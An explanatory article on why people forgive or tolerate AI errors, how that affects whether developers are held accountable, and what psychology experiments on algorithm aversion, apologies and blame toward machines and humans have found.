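# Public forgiveness of AI errors and the accountability of developers

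## From an AI error to a consequence for its developer

Public forgiveness of AI errors is a loose name for the leniency that people sometimes show when an artificial intelligence (AI) system, rather than a person, makes a harmful mistake. Psychologists have documented an algorithmic outrage deficit, meaning that discrimination by an algorithm angers people less than the same discrimination by a person. But they have also documented algorithm aversion, a preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's, especially after people see the algorithm err. Leniency matters for AI governance because of its effect on companies. Public anger is one of the pressures that push a company to disclose a failure, pay for the harm and repair the product. If people let AI errors pass, that pressure may drop. How far it drops depends on the steps between an error and a consequence for the company, and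 a small dispute over an airline ticket illustrates most of them.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and a page linked from the same reply contradicted it. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the refund within a week. An airline employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

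Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, for which the airline was responsible.

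### What people mean by forgiving an AI

If Moffatt had not complained, an onlooker might have called this forgiveness, a word that covers several reactions with quite different consequences for the airline. One is continued use, which reveals little about what a customer thinks of the mistake. A customer can keep asking the chatbot questions, or keep flying with the airline, because the alternatives are worse.

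Excusing is a judgment about fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness*, people excuse an agent when it had no choice, acted under coercion, was seriously impaired or was ignorant through no fault of its own. "It's only a machine" is roughly this kind of excuse, because a chatbot cannot be expected to know better. But it excuses only the chatbot, and a person who accepts it may blame the airline all the more, since the airline chose to put the chatbot in front of customers and could have checked its answers.

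Most philosophers hold that a person who forgives in the strict sense, rather than excuses, still believes that the other party did wrong and had no good excuse, but stops holding the wrong against them. A minority dispute the sharp line between forgiving and excusing, and mitigating circumstances can lead a victim to do some of each. Even so, if survey respondents assign little blame for an AI's error, they are excusing someone, and their answers don't show whether they would forgive a company they thought was at fault.

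Letting the company off is different again, because it means giving up the claim against it. A victim can forgive and still want the money. *In Defence of Unconditional Forgiveness*, by Garrard and McNaughton, argues that a victim can forgive without condoning the offence, and can still blame and even punish the offender. Other philosophers think that a victim who goes on punishing has not really forgiven. It is easier to find people in ordinary life who drop a claim without forgiving, such as a furious customer who decides that C$650 is not worth a year of emails. The airline pays that customer no compensation, although it would pay the full amount to a customer who forgave it but filed a claim.

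The word "public" is also a problem, because on a common view only the victim can forgive a wrong, as only a creditor can cancel a debt. Some philosophers think third parties can forgive too if they have a suitable tie to the victim or to the kind of wrong, but most people who read about the airline's chatbot had no such tie and had lost nothing. "Tolerance" is a safer word for what the public does, since it covers excusing, forgiving and merely putting up with errors.

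### Who has to answer, and for what

Air Canada was the chatbot's deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use. Moffatt was the user, the person who gives the system its task or acts on its output. The developer is the company that builds an AI system or the model inside it, and may be the same firm as the deployer. Nobody learned who the developer was in this case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the Canadian law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

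Public anger over an AI error may not lead to consequences for the developer. Lucia Dorian of the law firm Pinsent Masons expected courts, at least initially, to place the risk of new AI tools on the companies that use them, particularly in disputes with consumers. She thought liability would be more complicated where one company develops a tool and others use it along a supply chain. A customer's claim affects a developer at the far end of such a chain only if the company using the tool passes the cost back under a contract or takes its business elsewhere.

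Sometimes the cost of an AI error falls on the user rather than the developer. *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (Information Age, August 2026) describes a former Aldi employee in Australia who claimed unfair dismissal despite being three days short of the six months' employment that the law requires. The worker kept filing AI-generated arguments that relied on the wrong date, despite repeated warnings from the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. Its deputy president, Michael Easton, held that the worker was responsible for checking eligibility and ordered the worker to pay $1,230 towards Aldi's costs. The order imposed nothing on any AI company. The worker had ample warning, whereas Moffatt had none, but in both cases AI advice (or something that looked like it) cost a person money, and the developer is not known to have paid anything.

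In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as fines and damages, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Under Bovens's definition, sanctions must be possible, but the forum does not have to impose them. Publishing information does not meet the definition, because no particular forum has to examine it.

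For AI errors, accountability takes three forms that an observer can check: reporting, liability and correction. Reporting means that the company discloses the incident to someone able to question it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for the harm or repair it, and correction is a change to the system that makes the error less likely. Each can occur without the others. Air Canada admitted the error to one customer, voluntarily promised a correction, and paid only when a tribunal ordered it to. The tribunal's order required only payment, not a change to the chatbot.

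### The steps in between

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), the standard account of how an injury turns into a dispute, divides the process into naming, blaming and claiming. In naming, a person recognises an experience as an injury. In blaming, the person attributes the injury to someone's fault and believes that something might be done about it. In claiming, the person asks the party at fault for a remedy, and if that party refuses or stalls, a dispute exists. Adding two later steps gives the route from an AI error to its consequence: someone notices the error, someone blames a party for it, someone complains or claims, an institution acts, and the company pays or changes the system.

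Many errors go unnoticed, so no one has the chance to forgive them. Felstiner and colleagues warned that apparent "tolerance" of an injustice may be a failure to perceive the injury. In their example, asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once shipyard workers stopped assuming that anyone who installed insulation for ten years would end up short of breath. Chatbot errors can be similarly hard to see. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *Courts to Companies* (2026), distinguished plain false outputs from confabulated policies, which are plausible rules that a system generates to fill a gap in its information. These rules reach customers through the company's own support channel, so customers have no reason to doubt them. Moffatt learned of the mistake from airline employees, and a customer who never asked for the refund would not have learned of it.

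Leniency towards AI most directly affects the blaming step, but it can also affect later steps, since a customer who partly excuses the company may complain less insistently or not at all. Companies also affect this by deciding how hard it is to complain. A California rule addresses that difficulty. From 1 January 2027, businesses must try to connect chatbot customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, PYMNTS reported in *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

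Institutions other than courts can also act on an AI error. In June 2026, Hughes's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (2026) described the case of Zack Giacomelli, a Canadian driver. An AI chatbot offered him C$27,162.79 for a BMW X3, enough to pay off the loan on the car. The dealer soon withdrew the offer and put the car's real value nearer C$20,000. According to Carscoops, the chatbot had never identified itself as AI, so until the dealer called, Giacomelli could not have made any special allowance for a machine. The dealer reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC News contacted it. The Drive reported that the dealer's sales manager told CBC that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the amount Giacomelli owed for the price the dealer would pay.

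Felstiner and colleagues wrote that only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes, and that most drop out early. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on whether chatbots can bind the businesses that use them, describes a case that fits this pattern. A shop's chatbot generated a coupon code for an 80% discount, and a customer placed a large order and paid a deposit. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was invalid, and the matter went no further.

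### Measuring leniency

Much of the evidence on blame comes from vignette experiments, in which people judge a short written scenario whose details vary at random. Using Moffatt's story, a researcher could tell half the participants that a chatbot gave the wrong refund advice and the other half that an employee gave the same advice in the same words, then ask everyone to rate the airline's blame from 1 to 7. Because chance decides who reads which version, a difference in average ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the one detail that changed.

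Researchers often express such a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

As an invented example, if readers of the employee version gave an average rating of 5.0, readers of the chatbot version gave 4.4, and the standard deviation was 1.5, then d would be 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers were bell-shaped and one person were picked at random from each group, a d of 0.4 would mean that the person who read about the employee assigned more blame about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With a d of 0.8, the figure would be only about 71%, so many people do not fit the pattern even when the effect is "large".

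These experiments are limited because the scenario tells participants that an error occurred, whereas many real errors go unnoticed. Participants also have lost no money and have no complaint form to fill in. No formula converts a d of 0.4 in blame into a percentage fall in complaints.

### A worked example

Small changes in the steps between an AI error and its consequence for the developer can still matter. In an example with invented figures, an AI system harms 1,000 people in a year. Of these, 10% report the harm to the company or an authority, 20% of those who report it pursue a claim, half of the claims succeed, and each successful claim costs the company $50,000. That makes 100 reports, 20 claims, 10 wins and a total cost of $500,000, or $500 per person harmed. The table shows how these results change if the win rate falls to 37%, if reporting halves, and if both happen (fractions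 of a win are averages).

| Invented scenario | Reports | Claims | Wins | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 10 | $500,000 |
| Win rate falls to 37% | 100 | 20 | 7.4 | $370,000 |
| Reporting halves to 5% | 50 | 10 | 5 | $250,000 |
| Both | 50 | 10 | 3.7 | $185,000 |

The total is the product of the steps, so a given percentage fall at any step lowers the total by the same percentage. Suppose a repair costing 300,000 dollars would prevent all the harms. A company that weighed this cost only against its bill for claims would make the repair at the starting point and with the lower win rate, but once reporting halved, paying the claims would be cheaper.

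In practice, the steps are less independent than in this example. If lenient customers drop their weakest grievances first, the remaining claims will be stronger and the win rate may rise, which would offset part of the loss. The example also covers only compensation, and a company may fix a fault after a single complaint, as Air Canada indicated it would.

Sanctions can also arise without public anger. To find negligent misrepresentation, Rivers asked whether the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, whether the information was misleading, whether the airline had been careless, whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information, and whether that reliance had caused a loss. Rivers did not consider the public's feelings about chatbots and decided the case on written submissions alone. Regulators can inspect on a schedule, and an insurer can raise a premium because its loss figures changed.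 To use invented numbers again, if a routine audit added a fine of 200,000 dollars that the repair would also have prevented, the bill in the most lenient scenario would rise from 185,000 to 385,000 dollars, making the repair once more the cheaper choice.

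## Whether people keep using an AI after it errs

Customers can put pressure on a developer by leaving, even if they never complain. How strong that pressure is depends partly on whether people stop using an AI system after seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists studied this before chatbots became common, and their two best-known findings seem to contradict each other. One is algorithm aversion. The other is algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

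### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people in a University of Pennsylvania laboratory to play a business school's admissions officer. Participants read details of past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model predicted the same ranks from the same details. Some participants first did 15 practice rounds in which they saw how accurate they were, how accurate the model was, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to bet on the model or on themselves for ten predictions, earning a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

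The model predicted the students' results more accurately than the participants did. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual results, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, compared with 0.16 for the participants' predictions. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own predictions miss, often by more, did not significantly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves.

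Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The pattern also held when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts rather than the participant's own. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human. The drop in use appeared even among these people, although in the smaller of two airline experiments it was too small to rule out chance.

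The size of the effect varied between experiments. Converted into Cohen's d, the published test results suggest that seeing both forecasters perform reduced the choice of the model by about 0.8 in the first admissions experiment but only about 0.3 in the larger airline experiment, which had 1,036 participants. In the airline experiment, among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make perfect predictions, 63% of those who had not watched it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. A drop of eight percentage points would be noticeable to a company, but most people in this group still chose the model after watching it.

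Inflated expectations explain some of this. Before seeing any results, participants in the larger airline experiment expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6. But they were just as unrealistic about themselves, expecting about 17 and getting 2, and their confidence in themselves barely changed. Their answers to exploratory questions may explain more. They rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they believed this, they would expect a person to correct an error but the model to repeat it.

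Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people would more readily "forgive" an admissions committee than an admissions algorithm. The experiments did not test forgiveness in the strict sense, because the model had not wronged anyone and participants only decided where to place a bet.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured something slightly different, which is how far people move towards advice:

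weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice when they revised their guesses. Someone who moved from 143 pounds to 153 had gone halfway and scored 0.5, while someone who ignored the advice scored 0. The average score was 0.45 among people told that the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told that it came from other people (d = 0.42). Similar gaps appeared when participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs and when they predicted whether a stranger would find someone attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to guess the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on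 average they predicted the opposite of what happened.

Both findings can be true because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Dietvorst's control groups had not seen it fail either, and they either preferred the model or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without feedback on accuracy, 88% of participants bet on the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% bet on it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion. Professional pride may add to that attachment. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 US national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source and made less accurate forecasts than lay people who received an algorithm's advice.

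People often begin by trusting an algorithm and trust it less after watching it make mistakes. This doesn't always happen. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err. The drop in trust also depends on people noticing the error, and Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the errors. Developers therefore have an incentive to make errors harder to see as well as to prevent them, since either can keep customers.

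### How strong the preference is now

Later meta-analyses pooled the results of these experiments. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to a person only when they think the AI is more capable than a human at the task and do not think the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI by d = 0.27 when both conditions held, and preferred humans by d = 0.50 when either did not.

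Fraud detection meets both conditions, according to *How we really judge AI* (2025), an article from MIT, the university of Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the research. Therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis do not, because people want someone who can see how their case differs from others. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the average for each combination of conditions, excluding eight outlying results. Positive averages mean that people preferred AI.

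| | AI seen as more capable | AI not seen as more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Personal treatment seen as unnecessary | +0.27 | −0.47 |
| Personal treatment seen as necessary | −0.43 | −0.36 |

Greater capability made little difference where people wanted personal treatment. Even under the conditions most favourable to AI, four in five new studies should find a result between −0.14 and +0.67, according to the supplement, so some would still find a slight preference for humans.

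Two other meta-analyses found a smaller aversion overall, and both found that it is shrinking. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, put the average at d = −0.21 across 76,142 participants. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, put it at −0.15 across more than 119,000. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, the data page for Zehnle's meta-analysis, the average was −0.42 in work published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in work published since 2020. In the recent work, people showed no aversion when judging AI's competence (0.02), but they still showed some in their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19).

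The evidence for the trend has several weaknesses. The three meta-analyses draw on overlapping fields and probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent results would be. The articles in Qin's collection stop in 2022 and those in Zehnle's in 2023, so they provide little evidence about people who have now used language models for years. The reviews also disagree on some points. Qin and colleagues found the preference for AI stronger with physical robots than with software, while Zehnle and colleagues found robots the least welcome kind of AI, though they had only 13 results on robots.

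These averages measure a general preference for AI or for people, whether or not anyone has seen a mistake. Two narrower results are more relevant to errors. In Zehnle's data, the aversion was strongest, at −0.53, in studies where the AI performed worse than the human. It was −0.23 where they performed equally well, and indistinguishable from zero where the AI did better. Li and colleagues found that people accepted AI considerably more when they thought it more capable than humans, but that describing its output as reliable made no detectable difference. People may care more about how an AI compares with the person it would replace than about its error rate alone. That does not fit well with the original aversion experiments, in which many participants saw the model outperform them and still bet on themselves.

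After accounting for other differences between the studies, Li and colleagues also found that people accept AI less in their behavior than in their stated attitudes. Qin's meta-analysis found a similar pattern. A survey in which people approve of an AI system may therefore overstate how many of them will use it.

### When the algorithm is the normal choice

Most explanations attribute algorithm aversion to algorithms seeming rigid, opaque or unable to learn. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, suspected that people judge whichever option is unusual more harshly, and that in most experiments the unusual option happened to be the algorithm.

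The researchers gave 594 people in the United States a fictional case about college admissions. A state commission slipped 30 applications from students who had failed to graduate into a batch of 100, and the screener missed 16 of them. The screener was a human officer for some participants and an algorithm for others. The researchers separately varied which of the two was the established method. Participants read that this method had been in place for ten years, that 85% of the field used it and that the system depended on it. Another 605 people read a similar case in which the inspector at a loudspeaker factory missed 12 of 30 faulty speakers. The table shows how many participants recommended future use of the human or algorithm that had erred.

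| Established method | Who made the error | Admissions | Loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 55% | 48% |
| Human | Algorithm | 11% | 6% |
| Algorithm | Human | 18% | 7% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 19% | 31% |

When humans were the norm, participants were about five times as likely to stick with an erring human as with an erring algorithm in the admissions case, and eight times as likely in the factory case. When algorithms were the norm, the gap disappeared in the admissions case, and participants in the factory case were more likely to stick with the algorithm. This strongly supports the idea that convention affects whether people stick with a human or an algorithm after an error.

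Whether humans or algorithms were the norm in admissions affected participants' opinion of the mistake much less than it affected their choice to turn to a human. Participants rated how serious the error was and how much continued use worried them, on scales from 1 to 6. With humans as the norm, the combined rating was 5.01 for the algorithm and 4.23 for the human (d ≈ 0.7). With algorithms as the norm, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60 (d ≈ 0.3). In that case, people still took the algorithm's error more seriously and it still worried them a good deal, but they no longer turned to a human more readily because of it.

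Being the norm protected the algorithm from extra punishment after it failed. Even so, the table shows that most participants then chose the human option, 81% in the admissions case and 69% in the factory case.

One weakness of these experiments is that Tariq and colleagues described the established method with several features at once, so they did not separate the effect of dependence on it from that of long or widespread use. A college that depends on its algorithm has a practical reason to keep it, because replacing it would be disruptive, and that reason has little to do with what feels normal. The researchers also did not register their plan of analysis in advance, which is commonly done to guard against picking favourable results afterwards.

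Still, the result suggests that as chatbots become the usual way to reach an airline or a bank, customers may tolerate errors that would once have made them phone instead, without judging those errors any less harshly. The shrinking aversion in the meta-analyses is consistent with this, but it could also reflect better AI or a change in what researchers chose to study.

### How companies win users back

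Companies can make people more willing to use an algorithm without waiting for habits to change. Researchers have tested many ways to do this, and some of the most effective leave the algorithm's accuracy unchanged.

One way to reduce people's avoidance of an algorithm is to call it a learning algorithm. If people avoid algorithms partly because they think a machine will repeat its mistakes, telling them that it improves should help. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 participants could earn money on financial or healthcare tasks. People used an algorithm more when it carried a "learning" label. Once the accuracy of the advice had improved past a certain threshold, use of the labelled algorithm also rose faster than use of the unlabelled one.

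That second result is reassuring because it suggests that users were paying attention to how well the algorithm did. But outside the laboratory, users can rarely check whether a company has fixed the particular fault that caused trouble, so they have to take a label that promises improvement on trust. A company can therefore keep customers without making the repair they were counting on.

Other methods change the setting in which people use the algorithm. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found a modest average effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting worked best, with an effect of 0.55 on a measure close to Cohen's d. Their promising examples include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Both can increase use without correcting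 any of the algorithm's errors.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. This could also affect accountability, since a user who adjusts an output has contributed to any mistake that follows, and a company might point to that if the user complained.

Chatbots also apologise often. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of apology in an experiment with 162 online participants. Participants read conversations in which a user called Alice caught a chatbot making an error. In one, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a young woman who liked problem-solving. In another, it cited an article that did not exist, and in a third it got the time of a booking wrong because of a time zone. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. A rote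 apology was a bare "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave the cause of the error, and an empathic one dwelt on the trouble it might have caused. The same correction followed each kind of apology.

Participants generally preferred the explanatory apology, but they favoured the empathic one after the biased career advice and had no clear favourite after the invented citation. On a scale from 1 to 7 combining "I would be angry" with "I would not use it again", the averages ranged from 3.27 for the bias to 3.69 for the invented citation, all a little below the midpoint. Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the booking error than after the bias or the invented citation, perhaps because a time-zone slip is easier to understand.

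These results show which apology people like, but not whether apologising keeps them using the chatbot, because every version included an apology. Every version also ended with the error corrected and Alice satisfied. People might react much less favourably to a chatbot that apologises and then gives another wrong answer, a familiar experience for users of language models.

Earlier research summarised by Ashktorab and colleagues comes closer to measuring the effect on use. People found robots that apologised more likable and were more willing to use them again, and they thought a robot more capable if it also offered a plan to fix the error. In an experiment by Kim and Song, a humanlike agent restored trust better when it attributed the error to itself, while a more machinelike agent did better when it attributed the error to something external. Other work found that admitting an internal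 fault, such as a failed module, preserved trust better than blaming something else. The advantage of blaming an external cause may therefore be limited to certain machines or situations.

The most relevant of these earlier findings for accountability is that an apology with an acknowledgement and an explanation did more for trust and willingness to return than compensation alone, although compensation could leave people more satisfied at the time. If that holds for AI products, a company that cares only about keeping its customers could apologize instead of paying them. An apology costs a chatbot's operator almost nothing per customer, and the software can produce one whether or not anyone at the company knows about the error.

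Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology. Its twelve features include that the party apologising is responsible for the wrong, accepts that responsibility and commits to reform. A chatbot may produce the right words for all of these, but the company that could change the system has not necessarily made any commitment, and a customer who accepts the chatbot's apology may have received nothing from the company.

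### What continued use reveals

The experiments above show how people choose between an AI and an alternative. Dietvorst's participants picked a forecaster, and Tariq's recommended one to a fictional college or factory. These choices are much weaker evidence of what people think the AI's maker owes them. Experiments on blame measure a different reaction, since a person may keep using an AI after it errs and still blame its maker harshly, or stop using it and blame the maker only a little.

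A customer can keep using a system and still want its maker to pay for an error. Someone whose accounting software miscalculates a tax bill may stay because it holds five years of records, and may also ask the company to cover the penalty. Another person may delete an app after one bad answer and never mention it to anyone. In laboratory studies, switching takes one click, so a decision to stay is stronger evidence of trust than it would be elsewhere.

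The chatbot apology experiment suggests that people can react mildly to an AI's error and still believe humans are responsible. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants how far chatbots control and answer for their own actions, about 31% of the explanations pointed to humans. One participant wrote, "The humans behind the AI are responsible." Others in that group thought users should check the output, so 31% is not the share who blamed developers.

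Losing customers and paying claims also put different pressures on a company. In a hypothetical example, an error costs 1,000 subscribers 100 dollars each. If 80 of them cancel a plan that costs 20 dollars a month, the developer loses 19,200 dollars in revenue over a year, and none of that money reaches the people harmed. If nobody cancels but 300 subscribers claim their losses and win, the developer pays 30,000 dollars and those 300 people get their money back. The users in the second case cost the developer more, even though they look more tolerant by the measure most of these experiments use.

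A company also learns little about what to fix when customers leave. It can see that a customer has cancelled, but it may not learn that an answer was wrong, let alone which one. To correct the error, it needs someone to describe it, and a customer annoyed enough to leave may not bother.

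## How people judge the same error by a machine and by a person

Whether customers complain about an AI's error depends partly on whether they blame anyone for it. Psychologists have run many experiments in which people judge the same mistake made by a machine or by a person. People blame the machine more in some experiments and the person more in others, and sometimes there is no detectable difference. Much of this conflict comes from differences between the experiments, which are easier to see with a theory of how people assign blame.

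### The steps that lead to blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) proposed the Path Model, in which people arrive at blame through a series of questions, and each answer determines what they ask next. Suppose an airline employee, rather than a chatbot, had given Jake Moffatt the wrong advice about refunds. An observer first notices that bad advice cost a bereaved customer money, which shouldn't have happened. The observer then asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, as when a storm cancels a flight, the observer may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame.

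If an agent did cause the harm, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally. An employee who lied to Moffatt gets very little blame if the reasons for the lie justify it and a great deal if they don't. For an honest mistake, the observer asks whether the employee had a duty to prevent the error and could have done so. Someone who had the refund policy open on the screen and didn't read it had both the duty and the ability, and gets more blame than someone working from an out-of-date manual, who had the duty but perhaps not the ability.

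Malle and colleagues also argued that blame must be justified. People can call an act "just wrong" without giving a reason, but anyone who blames an agent has to be ready to explain why that agent deserves it, usually by citing what the agent knew, intended or could have done. This distinguishes blame from anger, which people can feel at the weather, and from a judgment of wrongness, which is about the act rather than the agent.

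### Where a machine fits badly

The early steps in assigning blame are easy to apply to the chatbot, because it gave the advice and the advice cost money. Intention is harder to judge, because if the chatbot had no reasons for misleading Moffatt, an observer has none to weigh. The airline has the duty to give customers correct information, and the chatbot's ability to avoid an error depends on its design and the information it was given. An observer might then treat the chatbot like a careless employee, look for a person responsible for it, or stop blaming anyone.

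Some people don't blame a machine for an error because they see it as a malfunction, not a wrong. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) distinguishes functional badness, such as being broken or unreliable, from moral badness, which violates a moral norm. Banks interviewed 28 non-experts about language models, and inaccuracy was among their most common complaints about using them. One had asked a chatbot how to jump-start a car and received incomplete instructions that "sounded really confident". That complaint involves both kinds of badness, since leaving out a step is a malfunction but unearned confidence is closer to bluffing.

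Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, tested a version of the Path Model on 2,647 people. Participants played an investigator looking into a collision that injured another driver. Some investigated a taxi with a human driver, and others investigated a self-driving car. They rated blame from 0 to 100 after a deliberately vague description, and again after learning whether the driver or car had wanted the crash, had intended it, could have foreseen it, could have prevented it and had tried to prevent it.

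When participants had only the vague description, they blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the human driver (64.0 against 59.8, d = 0.16). The difference disappeared once they had all the evidence. They used the same kinds of evidence for both, but evidence that the crash was intentional added about 12 points to the human's blame and only about 6 to the car's. Contrary to the model, drivers and cars that could not have prevented the crash got 4.6 points more blame than those that could, perhaps because participants thought such drivers and cars should not have been on the road.

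The more of a mind people see in a machine, the more they see it as able to intend harm. Psychologists often divide this "mind perception" into two dimensions. Agency is the ability to plan and act, and experience is the ability to feel things such as pain, fear or guilt. People typically see humans as high in both, and machines as middling in agency and low in experience.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) varied a machine's agency and experience separately. Its 625 British participants read about "Alice", who was either a human or one of four machines with high or low agency and high or low experience. Alice then did things such as digging through an unmarked grave with an excavator, giving women lower pay rises and injuring a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a tree. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was.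 They judged the machine more like the human when it was described as having more agency, but not when it was described as having more experience.

If a developer advertises an AI system as an agent that plans and decides for itself, people may judge its errors more as they would judge a person's. That would help the developer after an accident but hurt it if the system seemed to have acted deliberately.

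### Accidents and unfairness

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) presents the broadest set of comparisons, from experiments with 5,904 people in the United States. Between 150 and 200 people read each version of a scenario.

In one scenario, a tsunami is heading for a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or take a 50% chance of saving everyone. When the gamble failed, participants thought the politician's decision more morally right than the algorithm's, and they liked the politician more. But they also rated the politician higher when the gamble succeeded, so some of their harshness towards the algorithm may have come from a dislike of letting a machine gamble with lives. When the politician or algorithm took the safe option, participants judged the two about equally.

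Participants also judged machines more harshly in traffic accidents. When a delivery vehicle swerved to avoid a falling tree and seriously injured a pedestrian, they considered the accident more harmful and less morally acceptable if the vehicle was driverless. They also saw slightly more intention in the driverless vehicle than in the human driver. Hidalgo and colleagues suggested that people see such an accident as bad luck when a human is driving and as an error when a machine is.

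The pattern reversed for unfairness. In these scenarios, an audit found that a human or a machine had discriminated against Hispanic, African American or Asian people in hiring, university admissions, pay or policing. Participants saw the human as more responsible than the machine and as acting more intentionally, and in several cases also judged the human's action more harmful and more wrong. The differences in wrongness were small, and clearest in university admissions. Participants also judged humans more harshly than machines for plagiarising lesser-known artists when writing songs and for wiping a bathroom floor with an old national flag.

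In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo summarised the pattern: "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." Most of the leniency towards humans is excusing rather than forgiving, since participants saw little intention in a human's accident. Judging humans by their intentions works against them when an act looks deliberate, as discrimination by a manager often does.

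Zhang and colleagues fitted a similar model to their own data, with wrongness, harm and intention each on a scale from 0 to 1:

human: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention

machine: wrongness = 0.199 + 0.334 × harm + 0.216 × intention + 0.158 × harm × intention

For an accident with high harm (0.8) and almost no intention (0.1), the formulas give a wrongness of 0.38 for the human and 0.50 for the machine. If intention rises to 0.9 and harm stays the same, the human's score more than doubles to 0.82, passing the machine's, which rises to only 0.77.

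These formulas are a rough guide, since they account for about half of the variation in judgments of the human but only about a quarter in judgments of the machines. They also treat harm and intention as fixed inputs, although participants' ratings of both depended partly on whether they read about a human or a machine. Hidalgo and colleagues made the same simplification and called it a "heroic assumption".

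People's expectations of a machine also affect how they judge it. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) described earlier findings that people blame robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice the one, and reported parallel judgments in the United States and Japan. But the effect may be fragile. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the original American experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, too small to rule out chance.

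### One driver or two

Experiments on driving seem to disagree most directly. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes that kill a pedestrian and involve a car with two drivers who share control. One drives while the other stands by to intervene, and either can be a human or a machine. In some stories the main driver steers correctly, but the standby driver wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. In others both make a mistake, because the main driver fails to avoid the pedestrian and the standby driver fails to intervene. The team questioned almost 5,000 people in total, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

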